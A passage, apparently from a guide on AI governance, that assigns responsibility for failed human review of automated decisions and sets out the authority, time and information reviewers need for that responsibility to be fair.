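| The decisive fact was in a database the reviewer could not open | Whoever designed the review |
| The supplier knew about a type of error and did not disclose it | The supplier |
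| The rule was unlawful or unjust | The official who approved it |
| A test showed a low catch rate and nothing changed | The person named in the test plan |

It is fair to hold reviewers responsible only if they have the authority, time and information to do the job. They must be able to reject an output, ask for more evidence and suspend a system that keeps failing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an override must not damage the reviewer's career, as it can where managers reward the number of cases closed. Reviewers need enough time for a full review, even on a busy day. They also need to see the original evidence, be told the machine's known weaknesses and its confidence in the case at hand, and have a source of information the machine did not use.

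If an organisation cannot provide these conditions, it should record the decision as made by machine and name the manager who chose to automate it. Unlike a reviewer with 40 seconds, that manager can change the workload, the software or the rule.
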